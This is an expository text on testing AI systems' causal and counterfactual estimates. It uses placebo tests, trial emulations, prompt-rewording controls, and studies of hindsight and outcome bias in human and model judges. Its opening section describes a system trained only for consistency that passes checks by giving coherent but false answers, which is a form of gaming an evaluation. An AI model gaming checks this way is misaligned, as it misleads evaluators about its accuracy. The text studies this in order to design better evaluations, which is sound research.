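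The system also passes the arithmetic test. Suppose 60% of people took the drug and 70% of them recovered, while 50% of the others recovered. The overall recovery rate was then 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%. The system's answers are that 62% of all people would have recovered if everyone had taken the drug, and that 50% of those who did not take it would have. These answers fit together, but they are wrong for any drug that changes recovery rates.

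Forecasting checks have a similar loophole. Paleka and colleagues note that always answering 50% passes three of their ten checks, but by the rules they list, it passes seven. It fails the conditional check because 50% × 50% is 25%, not 50%. This may be one reason that check was a better guide to accuracy than most.

Adding more checks makes them harder to pass with a simple strategy, but a detailed and consistent fiction can still pass. If asked hundreds of questions about a world in which Reagan lost the 1980 election, the conservatives and liberals who disagreed about Reagan and the Cold War could each give consistent answers, although the two groups' answers would differ throughout.

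Training a system to be coherent could make its errors harder to find. If it gives 66% for the whole population and 80% for people who went without the drug, the evaluator can at least tell from the contradiction that something is wrong. A system rewarded only for consistency gets the same reward for raising the 66% to 74% as for lowering the 80% to 60%. If 66% was correct and the system raises it, both answers will be wrong and the evaluator will no longer see a contradiction. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary look for checks that the system is likely to fail. This would make it harder for the system to pass by memorizing a few checks, but answers that are consistent and false would still pass.

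Including some questions whose answers are known fixes this. If a trial shows that 66% recover with the drug, the system that always answers "no difference" fails because it predicted 62%, and so does the system that raised its answer to 74%. Using consistency, we can then infer from the trial's result that 60% of the people who went without the drug would have recovered with it.

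## Checking estimates where the true effect is known: flu vaccination and job training

Some true effects are known from trials, and others are known because they must be zero. For example, a flu vaccine cannot prevent flu deaths in weeks when hardly anyone has flu. If a method estimates that the vaccine greatly reduced deaths in those weeks, the method is wrong.

Jackson and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors*, used this fact to check the many studies that had found vaccinated older people much less likely to die during the flu season than unvaccinated ones. Jackson and colleagues followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over during an eight-year period and made the same comparison before, during and after the flu seasons. The relative risks below are for vaccinated people compared with unvaccinated ones.

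| Period | Relative risk of death | Relative risk of a hospital stay for pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flu season | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| During the flu season | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| After the flu season | 0.74 | 0.95 |

Before flu season, when the vaccine had no flu to prevent, vaccinated people had a 61% lower risk of death than unvaccinated people, probably because healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated. During the season the gap shrank to 44%, so this confounding was large enough to account for the whole gap.

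Dividing 0.56 by 0.39 does not correct the estimate, because the result, 1.44, would mean that the vaccine raised deaths by 44%. More plausibly, the difference in health between the groups shrank over time. People close to death in autumn may seldom get vaccinated, and once they have died, the survivors in the two groups are more alike. If the relative risk without any vaccine effect rose steadily from 0.39 to 0.74, it would have been about 0.54 in between, close to the observed 0.56.

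That leaves no visible benefit, but the vaccine could still have one. If flu caused 5% of deaths during the season and the vaccine prevented half of those, it would lower total deaths by only 2.5%, which is far too little to detect given a bias of this size. The University of Bristol's *Benefits of flu vaccine substantially overestimated says study* also stresses that the research does not rule out a benefit from vaccinating older people.

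Adjusting for the diagnoses in people's medical records made the bias worse, moving the estimates further from 1 in all three periods. A companion study compared 252 people who had died during a flu season with 572 others of similar age. It suggests that the diagnoses missed people's need for help with things like walking or bathing. Those who needed such help were more likely to die and less likely to get vaccinated.

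Researchers can also use the weeks before flu season to test whether a better adjustment works. According to MDedge, a 2008 study led by Michael Jackson found that the vaccine appeared to cut the risk of pneumonia by 40% in those weeks. After the researchers controlled for frailty and illness, the apparent effect essentially disappeared, which made the same adjustment more believable for the flu season.

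*Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases* found the same pattern among about 140,000 older people in Manitoba. Its estimates of the vaccine's benefit were higher before the flu season than during it, and adjustment again increased them. In Ontario, *Effectiveness of Inactivated Influenza Vaccines in Preventing Influenza-Associated Deaths and Hospitalizations* used weeks of low flu activity to correct the estimate, not just to test it. It compared those weeks with weeks of high flu activity among vaccinated and unvaccinated people, so that any steady difference in health between the two groups would cancel out. It estimated that the vaccine prevented 22% of flu-associated deaths (95% interval −6% to 42%).

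### What each kind of placebo test assumes

The comparison before the flu season is a placebo test. It applies a method where the true effect is zero, so any estimated effect is error. Epidemiologists also call this a negative control. *Negative controls and how to use them* follows a framework by Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010). The test requires that the action have no effect in the placebo comparison and that the hidden confounding be the same as in the comparison of interest.

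In *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference*, Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe classify these tests by whether the researcher changes the outcome, the treatment or the population. They illustrate all three types with Peisakhin and Rozenas's study of Ukraine's 2014 election. Places with better reception of Russian television news voted more for pro-Russian parties, but they might have voted that way even without the broadcasts.

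| What changes | Placebo comparison | What the researcher has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Whether news reception predicts the share of Russian speakers | The broadcasts did not change this share, which is related to the same loyalties as the vote |
| Treatment | Whether reception of Russian sports channels predicts votes | Sports programmes do not sway voters, and local loyalties are related to sports reception as they would be to news reception |
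| Population | Whether news reception predicts votes among people with satellite television | These people do not rely on the ground signal, but the same confounding would affect them |
| Period | Whether vaccination predicts deaths before the flu season | The vaccine cannot act yet, and the groups already differ in the ways that matter later |

Peisakhin and Rozenas found no relationship in the sports or satellite comparisons, which supports their claim that the news broadcasts changed votes.

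Testing an earlier period is a kind of outcome test. The period can begin after the action if the action takes time to work. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* describes a COVID-19 vaccine study that could use infections in the first 10 days after vaccination, when the vaccines were thought to have no effect yet.

Some of these assumptions are easy to doubt. Another study discussed by Eggers and colleagues estimated how an American ban on assault weapons affected gun murders in nearby parts of Mexico, with suicides and accidents as placebo outcomes. But the ban could in principle have affected suicides too, so a change in suicides would not necessarily indicate confounding. In the sports comparison, places that receive one Russian channel well may also receive the others well, so sports reception could predict votes even if only the news had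 changed them. Researchers therefore need to control for news reception.

### Why a pass can be weak evidence

Suppose a researcher initially thinks that a method is equally likely to be sound or biased, and that a sound method fails the placebo test 5% of the time by chance. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the method is sound after a pass = odds before × (chance that a sound method passes ÷ chance that a biased one passes).

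| Chance that a biased method fails | Chance that the method is sound after a pass | Chance that it is sound after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (the placebo comparison does not share the bias) | 50% | 50% |
| 10% (too few data) | 51% | 33% |
| 80% (enough data, same bias) | 83% | 6% |

In the first two rows, passing the test gives the researcher almost no reason for confidence. Eggers and colleagues cite Hartman and Hidalgo's observation that researchers tend to present passes as validation even when their tests had very little power to detect a bias.

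Hartman and Hidalgo recommend assuming that a method has a large bias unless the data rule one out. Suppose the placebo estimate is 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 5, and the main estimate is 6 points. The placebo estimate is not significantly different from zero, so the method passes an ordinary test. But the data are compatible with a bias of up to about 11 points, so the whole main estimate could be bias.

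*Negative controls* adds that two biases can cancel out in the placebo comparison but not in the main one. A failed placebo test can also mislead, because errors in measuring the placebo outcome could cause the failure even without confounding.

Repeated attempts weaken the test further. A biased method that fails the test 80% of the time has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. A researcher who tries ten versions of an analysis and reports only the one that passes has given very little evidence that it is unbiased.

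### Job training with the control group removed

Placebo tests cannot show whether a method would detect a real effect. Robert LaLonde tested this in 1986 using a randomized trial of the National Supported Work programme, which trained Americans with very poor job prospects. Imbens and Xu (2024) recount the study and reanalyse its data in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*.

In the trial, training raised 1978 earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women. LaLonde then set aside the trial's control group and compared the trainees with people from the CPS and PSID surveys, as an economist without a trial might have done. The standard methods of the time gave widely varying estimates, many large and negative.

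The surveyed men were very different from the trained ones. In 1975, before the training, men in the trial earned about $3,000 on average, compared with $14,000 in the CPS group and $19,000 in the PSID group.

Later researchers have mostly used a subset of 185 trained men whose 1974 earnings are also on record. For them, the trial's estimate is $1,794. Subtracting the surveyed men's average earnings from the trained men's gives about −$8,500 with the CPS group and −$15,200 with the PSID group. Imbens and Xu applied a range of modern methods that adjust for age, education, past earnings and other characteristics. With the CPS group, all the estimates were positive and several were close to $1,794. With the PSID group, they ranged from $4 to $2,420.

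Imbens and Xu warn that the seemingly impressive results with the CPS group may have made researchers too confident. The same methods failed on LaLonde's original, larger sample of men, which lacks data on 1974 earnings. Most of those estimates were negative, although the trial showed a gain.

The methods also failed a placebo test. Training could not have changed what the men had earned in 1975, and the estimates using the trial's own control group were close to zero. But with either survey group, every method produced a large negative estimate of the effect on 1975 earnings.

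The estimates for 1978 could still be right despite this failure. To use 1975 earnings as the outcome, Imbens and Xu had to leave 1975 earnings and employment out of the adjustment. The main analysis includes both, and they may be the confounders that were missing from the test. But an economist without the trial would have had no good evidence that the 1978 estimates were right.

A study of Massachusetts lottery players did much better. It had six years of earnings data from before the players won, and its placebo tests strongly supported the assumption that no important confounder was missing.

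Estimates can also be accurate on average but wrong about who benefits. For each trained man, Imbens and Xu estimated the effect of training on men with his characteristics. These estimates ranged from −$236 to $3,817 with the trial's control group, and from −$5,667 to $7,102 with the CPS group. More than a quarter of the CPS estimates were negative, even though their average was close to the trial's.

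### Repeating 32 drug trials with insurance records

Job training provides only a few known effects to check estimates against. The RCT-DUPLICATE project set out to repeat 32 drug trials using American insurance records. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) describes how the researchers copied each trial's rules about who could take part, which treatments to compare and what to measure. The researchers then found people in the records who had started one of the treatments and matched them on more than 100 characteristics. They published their plan for each study before comparing outcomes between the treatments.

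The table shows five of the results. A hazard ratio below 1 means the bad outcome occurred at a lower rate with the drug than with the alternative.

| Trial | Condition | Trial result | Records, adjusted | Records, before matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER | Diabetes | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| HORIZON-PFT | Osteoporosis | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| CAROLINA | Diabetes | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| PARADIGM-HF | Heart failure | 0.80 | 1.02 | 0.95 |
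| IMPACT | Lung disease | 0.85 | 1.13 | 1.22 |

Matching removed most of an exaggerated benefit for LEADER and showed a benefit for HORIZON-PFT that did not appear in the unmatched records. But the estimates from the records did not show the benefits found in PARADIGM-HF and IMPACT. The researchers produced their estimates for CAROLINA and one other trial before those trials' results were public, so they could not have adjusted their methods to match those results.

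Across the project, the correlation between the trial results and the estimates from insurance records was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the researchers could copy closely and 0.53 for the other 16. They defined "closely" only after the main analysis, so the contrast may be exaggerated. They had also chosen trials that seemed suitable for copying with insurance records.

A broader review found less agreement. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collected 106 such comparisons, including those from RCT-DUPLICATE. The correlation between the emulations' results and the trials' results was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 emulations that copied their trials most closely.

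In 79% of the pairs, the difference between the two results was small enough to be due to chance. This measure favours imprecise studies, for the same reason that a weak placebo test is easy to pass. In the kidney-disease trial DAPA-CKD, the hazard ratio was 0.61. The estimate from insurance records was 0.80, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.26, and RCT-DUPLICATE counted this as agreement.

A mismatch does not always mean that the estimate from the records is wrong. Wang and colleagues cite research by Heyard and colleagues, who found that three features of the trials explained much of the disagreement. One was that some trials made patients stop their usual medicines when they joined. Patients in ordinary care would rarely do this, so such a trial partly measures the effect of stopping those medicines, and the study based on records measures a slightly different effect.

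*Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) observes that the decisive check in RCT-DUPLICATE was comparison with a trial, and often no trial exists. One proposal is to measure the error in a records-based estimate against an existing trial, then use it to correct the estimate for a new use of the same drug. If the trial's hazard ratio is 0.80 and the records give 0.88, the records-based estimate is too high by a factor of 1.1. Dividing an estimate of 0.90 for the new use by 1.1 gives 0.82. *TrialCalibre* (2026) outlines how AI agents might automate this. The correction assumes that the bias is the same for the new patients, but in the flu study the bias apparently changed within months, even among the same people.

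### Asking an AI system about effects that are zero

An evaluator can test an AI system in the same ways. For example, the evaluator could give the system older people's records and ask it to estimate how much vaccination reduced deaths in the weeks before the flu season. If the system estimates a large reduction, it has mistaken the better health of vaccinated people for an effect of the vaccine.

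Some of the questions should have answers other than zero, to catch a system that always answers zero. OHDSI's *Method Validity*, a guide to research with health records, recommends checking statistical methods on both zero and nonzero effects. The evaluator also has to disguise the data, since a language model may have read about the flu study and could repeat the answer from memory.

### Rewording as a placebo for edited prompts

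Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show why tests that edit a prompt, like those in CHIVE, need a placebo comparison. They gave 919 medical exam questions to DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, and then switched the patient's gender. The model changed its answer 14.9% of the time, but it also did so 14.1% of the time when they instead reworded one sentence without changing its meaning. Without the rewording test, an evaluator might have concluded that gender affected about one answer in seven.

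The placebo edit has to be about as large as the edit being tested. When Yang and colleagues reworded 5% of a patient description, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer to one question 6% of the time, compared with 14% when they reworded 60%. Comparing a one-word edit with a rewritten paragraph could therefore hide a real effect.

They used rewordings of matching size to re-examine an earlier finding that a patient's gender and writing style influenced the medical advice of two Llama models. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant. All five involved adding expressive language, such as "really" and exclamations, to the smaller model's prompts, and none concerned gender.

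Running the original prompt several times is not an adequate substitute for rewording it. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the edit changed the answers by more than the model's ordinary variation between runs, but in 12 of those 14, the change was not significantly larger than the change from rewording.

Yang and colleagues also checked that their method could detect an effect. When they switched the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the two models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time. But that effect is very large, and with only 100 patient descriptions, the method could have missed a small one. A rewording may also accidentally change the meaning, which would make the placebo effect too large and real effects harder to detect.

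Counting changed answers can hide a bias if the evaluator ignores which way they changed. Suppose that, out of 100 patients, switching the patient's gender causes 15 to lose a painkiller recommendation, while rewording causes 7 to lose one and 7 others to gain one. The totals, 15 and 14, are nearly equal, but only the gender edit puts patients at a systematic disadvantage.

Yang and colleagues found a small bias of this kind when Qwen3-32B judged from short biographies whether people were professors or nurses. Changing a man's biography to a woman's lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to lower a 50% probability to 38%. But the model was usually so certain that gender edits changed its answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did.

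### An AI agent and the job-training data

AI agents can now estimate effects from records by themselves, which makes LaLonde's test useful again. *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference* (Chou, Alexandre and colleagues, 2026) applies the test to oci-agent, which Netflix developed for its own research. In oci-agent, a language model, here Claude Sonnet 4.6, runs a prescribed series of analyses, and a "critic" role then judges whether the result is reliable. The agent received data on the trained men and one of the survey groups, but not the trial's control group.

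The $1,794 figure is well known, so the model could have recited it from memory. To check, the researchers resampled the records, renamed the columns and added various known amounts to the trained men's earnings. Recited estimates would have stayed near $1,794, but when Sonnet was given the disguised data without the agent's tools, its estimates rose by about 80 cents for each dollar added.

When the agent used its tools, its median error was 19% of the trial's estimate (about $340) for the CPS group and 52% (about $930) for the PSID group. When Sonnet wrote its own analysis code, its error was not reliably below 100%, which is the error from always answering zero.

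The critic approved the PSID estimates in only one of the 20 resampled datasets, because so few of the surveyed men resembled the trained ones. On 231 simulated datasets, the 192 estimates it approved were significantly more accurate than the 39 it rejected. For a user who has no trial to check against, knowing which estimates to distrust may be as useful as a smaller average error.

But the 20 datasets are resamples of the same people, so they amount to a single test. The good result for the CPS group may also be partly luck, because modern methods failed the placebo test on the same data. The agent mainly checks whether the groups have similar recorded characteristics and whether each person could plausibly have been in either group. Neither check can reveal a confounder missing from the records.

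An agent that tries many analyses can also find effects that aren't real. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) had agents analyse experiments built from real databases, with randomly assigned treatments and known effects. Agents produced more false positives when they were allowed to use the same outcomes both to choose an analysis and to estimate the effect.

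A harder version of LaLonde's test would give an agent the disguised CPS data and score whether it runs the placebo test on 1975 earnings without being told to. An agent that found the large false effect and warned the user not to rely on its estimate for 1978 would deserve more credit than one that reported $1,794 without checking.

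## How people and model judges rate counterfactual claims

Nobody can run a trial, a replay or a placebo test to answer the question "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" An answer might discuss maps, taxis and protest movements at length, but evaluators have no record to compare it with, so they can only judge its reasoning. They usually know what actually happened, and that knowledge can change how good the reasoning looks to them.

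### Knowing how it ended

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted in 2003) describes an experiment in which students in Israel read a short account of a real but unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group was not told the result. Four other groups were each told a different result, only one of which was true. Everyone then estimated how likely each of the four results had been, given the account.

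| Result of the war | Estimate of people who knew no result | Estimate of people who believed this result had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Across four events, learning that a result had occurred raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. This increase may be justified, because a result can be evidence about the situation that produced it. For example, if the Gurkhas won, the heat and cold may have hurt the British more than the account suggested.

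Hindsight bias appeared when Fischhoff asked new groups to answer as they would have if they had not known the result. Their estimates were still 9.2 points higher than those of people who didn't know it. People who tried to guess the answers of uninformed students made a similar error of 8.7 points.

Knowing the result also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers had learned to be cautious only after some sharp defeats. On a seven-point scale, people who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. An evaluator could therefore find the same argument well supported or irrelevant, depending on which side they believed had won.

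Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, found a bias of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, and a bias of only 0.12 standard deviations when they pooled all the comparisons. The other failure may be the same experiment, since both studies also looked at depressive symptoms and their reports describe the result in nearly the same words.

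The size of hindsight bias also depends on what researchers measure. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people remembered their earlier expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, but rated the outcome as less foreseeable after learning it than before. So an evaluator can't correct for the bias by subtracting a standard amount.

### A bad result makes a decision look worse

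People who know the exact risks of a decision can still judge it by its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students twice rated the decision to operate, once after reading that the operation had succeeded and once after reading that the man had died.

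In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated this case with 692 people. Each person read only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier rating from memory.

| Study | Who decided | Rating after success | Rating after death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Baron and Hershey | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
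| Aiyer and colleagues | Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

A large survey described in *Twin-2K-500* (2025) found a similar gap, with ratings of 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure. Experience may not prevent outcome bias, since PsyPost's *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* reports it among experienced pilots.

Baron and Hershey's students mostly felt that outcomes should not count. But when participants in the larger study were asked whether they should take the outcome into account, their average answer was above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). They answered after giving their ratings, so some may have been justifying what they had just done. Only 44 people said the outcome should not count, and even they gave higher ratings after success (1.71) than after death (0.96). Reminding evaluators to be fair may therefore not be enough, because most of them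 don't consider it unfair to judge a decision by its result.

People are sometimes right to judge a decision by its outcome. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome can reveal something about what the decision-maker knew. If a bridge collapses and we know nothing else, we can reasonably suspect that the engineers ignored a warning. Outcome bias is the tendency to keep using the outcome after learning everything the decision-maker knew.

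### How the two biases distort a grade

Suppose the man with the heart condition dies during the operation, and an AI system claims both that he would have lived longer without it and that the physician should have advised against it.

The first claim is almost certainly true, because he died at once from the operation and could have expected about ten more years without it. The second claim is much weaker. If patients who survive the operation live to 70 on average, having it gives an average of 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years, compared with 10 without it. The operation also relieves the pain. The physician's advice was therefore reasonable, although it turned out badly.

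The evaluator has to use the man's death to grade the first claim but ignore it when grading the second, which criticizes the physician. Outcome bias makes that criticism look better than it is. If the operation had succeeded, the evaluator would probably have given the same criticism a lower grade, even though the risks would have been the same.

Hindsight bias distorts the grading of stated risks. In Fischhoff's experiment, learning that a result had occurred roughly doubled the odds people gave it. Suppose a building project had a 20% chance of running out of money, and it did. An evaluator with this bias would double the odds from 1:4 to 1:2, which puts the risk at 33%. An AI system that correctly said 20% would then seem to have understated the risk, while one that said 33% would seem accurate.

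Hindsight bias can make the claim that another action would have turned out better seem less or more plausible than it should. Suppose a project with an expensive design fails, and someone claims that a cheaper design would have saved it. An evaluator may underrate this claim if they blame the circumstances and see the failure as inevitable, or overrate it if they blame the choice of design and see the failure as its obvious consequence.

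A model trained on such grades would learn to criticize whatever came before a bad result and defend whatever came before a good one. Evaluators would like these answers, but the answers wouldn't help anyone choose between two designs.

### Experts who grade by their theories

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reports that political experts tended to accept historical counterfactuals that fit their theories and reject those that did not. For example, conservative specialists on the Soviet Union were more willing than liberal ones to accept that the Cold War would not have ended so early without Reagan. Experts also looked harder for flaws in evidence that contradicted their views.

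This makes a panel's verdict hard to interpret. Suppose seven of ten evaluators are conservatives, three are liberals, and all of them vote according to their politics. An answer that credits Reagan with ending the Cold War passes by seven votes to three. With seven liberals and three conservatives, the same answer fails by the same margin. Adding more evaluators makes the result more stable but not more accurate.

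In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) describes a habit that could help, which the economist Albert Hirschman called "self-subversion". For example, a liberal who dislikes Reagan might concede that the Soviet Union could have survived without Reagan's policies, and a conservative might concede that it could have collapsed anyway. Tetlock considers this habit integral to good forecasting. Choosing evaluators who have it seems sensible, but finding out whether they grade more accurately would require something like the FOCUS programme's simulated histories.

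### Do language models have these biases?

Language models that grade answers may show hindsight bias because they learned from text by people who mostly knew how events had turned out. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested models for this bias with 90 everyday situations, each with two possible results. The models estimated how likely a result was, either without knowing what had happened or after being told and asked to ignore it.

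GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, at both of its tested settings, rated the known result as slightly less likely than they had in foresight, which is the opposite of the human bias. When the models were not asked to set the result aside, estimates were 3.9 points higher for Sonnet and 0.9 points higher for Gemini's higher setting. The models may have been overcorrecting, although Jhang notes that the situations could also have been in their training data. Jhang also cites Matsuura and colleagues, who found shifts consistent with hindsight bias when models compared clinical timelines.

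These tests measured probability estimates, which may not predict how a model grades an argument. A more direct test would have a model grade the same criticism of a decision several times, with only the reported outcome changed each time. If the evaluator asks the model only whether the decision was reasonable, and supplies everything the decision-maker knew, the outcome is a placebo. Like the rewording of a prompt, it should not affect the grade, so any consistent difference between the grades is outcome bias.

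Other biases in model judges are better documented. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists several, including favoring longer answers and answers in a certain position. Another is overlooking faulty reasoning and checking only whether the final result is correct. This is especially unhelpful for the smartphone question, which has no known correct result. A judge that grades only the conclusion will probably reward whichever one it already rates as plausible.

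*Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) compared systems that advise on a series of interventions. A model judge gave its highest rating to the system whose advice led to the worst outcomes. The paper attributes this mismatch to that system's long, confident answers, which recommended too many interventions. The outcomes came from a model rather than real cases, so the size of the problem in practice is uncertain.

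Stronger judges have smaller biases, but still have some. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) had eight models choose between pairs of answers, then choose again with the order swapped. The weakest model, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32% of its verdicts, compared with 12–15% for several versions of the stronger MiniMax model.

The study also found that majority votes among judges helped less than expected, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. If each of n judges has an error of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is r, their average grade is only as precise as the average of

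n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.5, this is 9/5, or 1.8. Adding more judges could never raise it above 2.

### WhatIfBench

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces WhatIfBench, a benchmark of 220 questions like the one about smartphones. Of these, 113 are about science and technology, 79 are about history and society, and 28 combine the two. The questions come from places where people discuss them for fun, including the website *xkcd What If* and a forum for writers of alternate history. The researchers considered 611 questions and rejected those with no clear premise or too little context to grade an answer.

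A model answers in ordinary prose. GPT-5.4 then grades the answer in two ways:

- For the process score, it breaks the answer into separate claims and draws a graph of how they are connected. It then checks each causal link and decides whether the answer's text explicitly supports it. The score is the percentage of links that pass.
- For the rubric score, it rates the answer from 1 to 10 on criteria written for that question, such as whether the answer covers the main mechanisms and admits uncertainty. The researchers convert the average to a percentage.

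The final score is the average of the process and rubric scores. GPT-5.5 did best of the six leading models tested, with 65.94% for process and 63.31% for the rubric, or 64.62% overall. Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 59.11%, and GLM-5.1 came last with 51.99%.

The process score measures whether an answer states its links clearly, not whether the links are true. Suppose an answer claims that without smartphones, fewer people would have used online maps, so more ships would have run aground because captains rely on their phones. This link could pass because the answer states the cause, the effect and the connection, even though ships have their own navigation equipment. An answer with ten clearly stated but false links could score 100%, while one with ten true links, five of them left for the reader to infer, would score 50%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not establish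 what is true in the real world.

The rubric offers some protection because it requires GPT-5.4 to lower the grade for serious factual errors, but GPT-5.4 can only penalize errors it recognizes. Two answers that reach opposite conclusions could both score well if each is detailed and cautious, and training a model on these scores would then not favor the true one.

How a counterfactual question is interpreted also depends on the rubric. One question asks what would have happened if American women had flown in combat in the Second World War. GPT-5.4 gave the sample answer only 3 out of 10 on the first criterion, because the answer did not identify an earlier change in American society that would have made this possible. An answer could therefore gain marks on this benchmark for backtracking, which means explaining how the imagined event came about, but backtracking counts as an error under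 CoBe's rules for rewriting stories.

Wang and colleagues also checked for other weaknesses. An answer that merely restated the question scored about 6%, and asking GPT-5.5 for longer or shorter answers made little difference to its score. But asking it for explicit causal reasoning lowered its process score on science questions from 73% to 64% and raised it on history and society questions from 57% to 68%. The score evidently depends partly on how a model presents its reasoning.

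With GPT-5.4 as the only judge, the scores might favour GPT-5.5, which comes from the same company. When Claude Sonnet 5 graded the answers instead, the ranking of the six models stayed the same and no final score moved by more than 1.57 points. GPT-5.5's score rose slightly, so favouritism does not explain its lead. Both judges used the same rubrics, though, and may have learned the same mistaken beliefs from similar training text, so their agreement shows that the scores are stable but not that they are accurate.

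The scores also correlated fairly well with people's scores (0.83, compared with 0.94 between one person and another). This is useful evidence that GPT-5.4 applies the criteria much as people do, but it doesn't show that the people were right about history. Any bias they share with the judge would raise the correlation.

General ability may account for much of the WhatIfBench ranking. Across the six models, this ranking correlated at 0.94 with an index of general capability, compared with 0.37 for the ranking on CounterBench, where each question has a definite answer. The two benchmarks' rankings correlated at only 0.2 with each other. These figures are imprecise because there were so few models. Still, a developer would learn little from the WhatIfBench ranking alone about whether a model is good at counterfactual questions in particular.

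### Keeping the outcome from the evaluator

The simplest way to avoid both hindsight bias and outcome bias is to grade an answer before anyone knows the outcome. If a hospital records an AI system's advice before an operation, evaluators can judge the reasoning before they learn whether the patient lived. But this only works for advice about a decision that is still open. If the claim is that a patient who died would have lived longer without the operation, the evaluator has to know that he died.

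An evaluator can grade both kinds of claim in two stages. The evaluator first sees only what the physician knew and grades the claim about the advice. The evaluator then learns the outcome and grades the claim about the patient, but cannot change the first grade.

Hiding the outcome seems more reliable than asking people to ignore it. When Fischhoff asked people to ignore the result, its influence fell only from 10.8 to 9.2 points, a difference that could easily be chance. The request worked better in a later experiment, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*. People who knew the outcome first gave it an average probability of 59%, then lowered this to 49% when asked to judge as if in foresight. Such requests may therefore work in some settings, but an evaluator who can withhold the outcome doesn't have to rely on them.

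Withholding the outcome is harder when the judge is a language model whose training data included it. If a prompt leaves out the end of the Cold War, the model's training can still influence its rating. Researchers have started to test whether models have learned such outcomes, as in *HindsightBench* (2026), and Jhang cites a study that found limits to instructing models to answer as if the outcome were unknown. A model whose training data ended before the event would be a better judge of how predictable it was. For the smartphone question, though, such a model would be so old that it would probably grade badly for other reasons.

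When the biasing fact is in the prompt, operators can remove it. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) applies this to discrimination and flattery. The same approach could work for a private business decision, since a model can't have read about the decision's outcome in training.

### Arguing for the opposite

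When the outcome can't be hidden from evaluators, they can, before grading, write down how things might have turned out differently. Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, found that hindsight bias shrank when people considered how they would have explained the opposite result. A 2021 replication of another experiment in that paper confirmed the bias itself among 608 people, with an effect size of 0.40 standard deviations (FORRT, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*).

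Asking people to list alternative outcomes can backfire if they are asked for too many. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found that people who tried to list many ways an event could have ended differently showed more hindsight bias than people who listed a few. Listing many was difficult, and people apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the actual result had been inevitable, so two or three alternatives are probably enough.

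For historical questions, asking evaluators to argue against their own side could also counteract political loyalties. A conservative could write the best case that the Soviet Union would have collapsed without Reagan, and a liberal the best case that it would have survived. If neither can produce a reasonable case, the panel would learn something about its evaluators. A language model can write both cases easily, but that ease could make every alternative seem plausible, the opposite of the effect that difficulty had on people.

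### Criteria for a good counterfactual argument

In the 1990s, Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging such arguments in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*. The table applies them to the smartphone question.

| Criterion | What an evaluator could ask |
|---|---|
| Clarity | Does the answer specify what is missing? Are there still tablets and simple mobile phones? |
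| Logical consistency | Do the steps fit together, and could they all occur in a world without smartphones? |
| Minimal rewriting of history | Does the answer change as few other facts as possible? |
| Consistency with theory | Does it fit what economists and other specialists have established? |
| Consistency with statistics | Does it fit known rates and trends? |
| Projectability | Does the reasoning imply something that we can check in the real world? |

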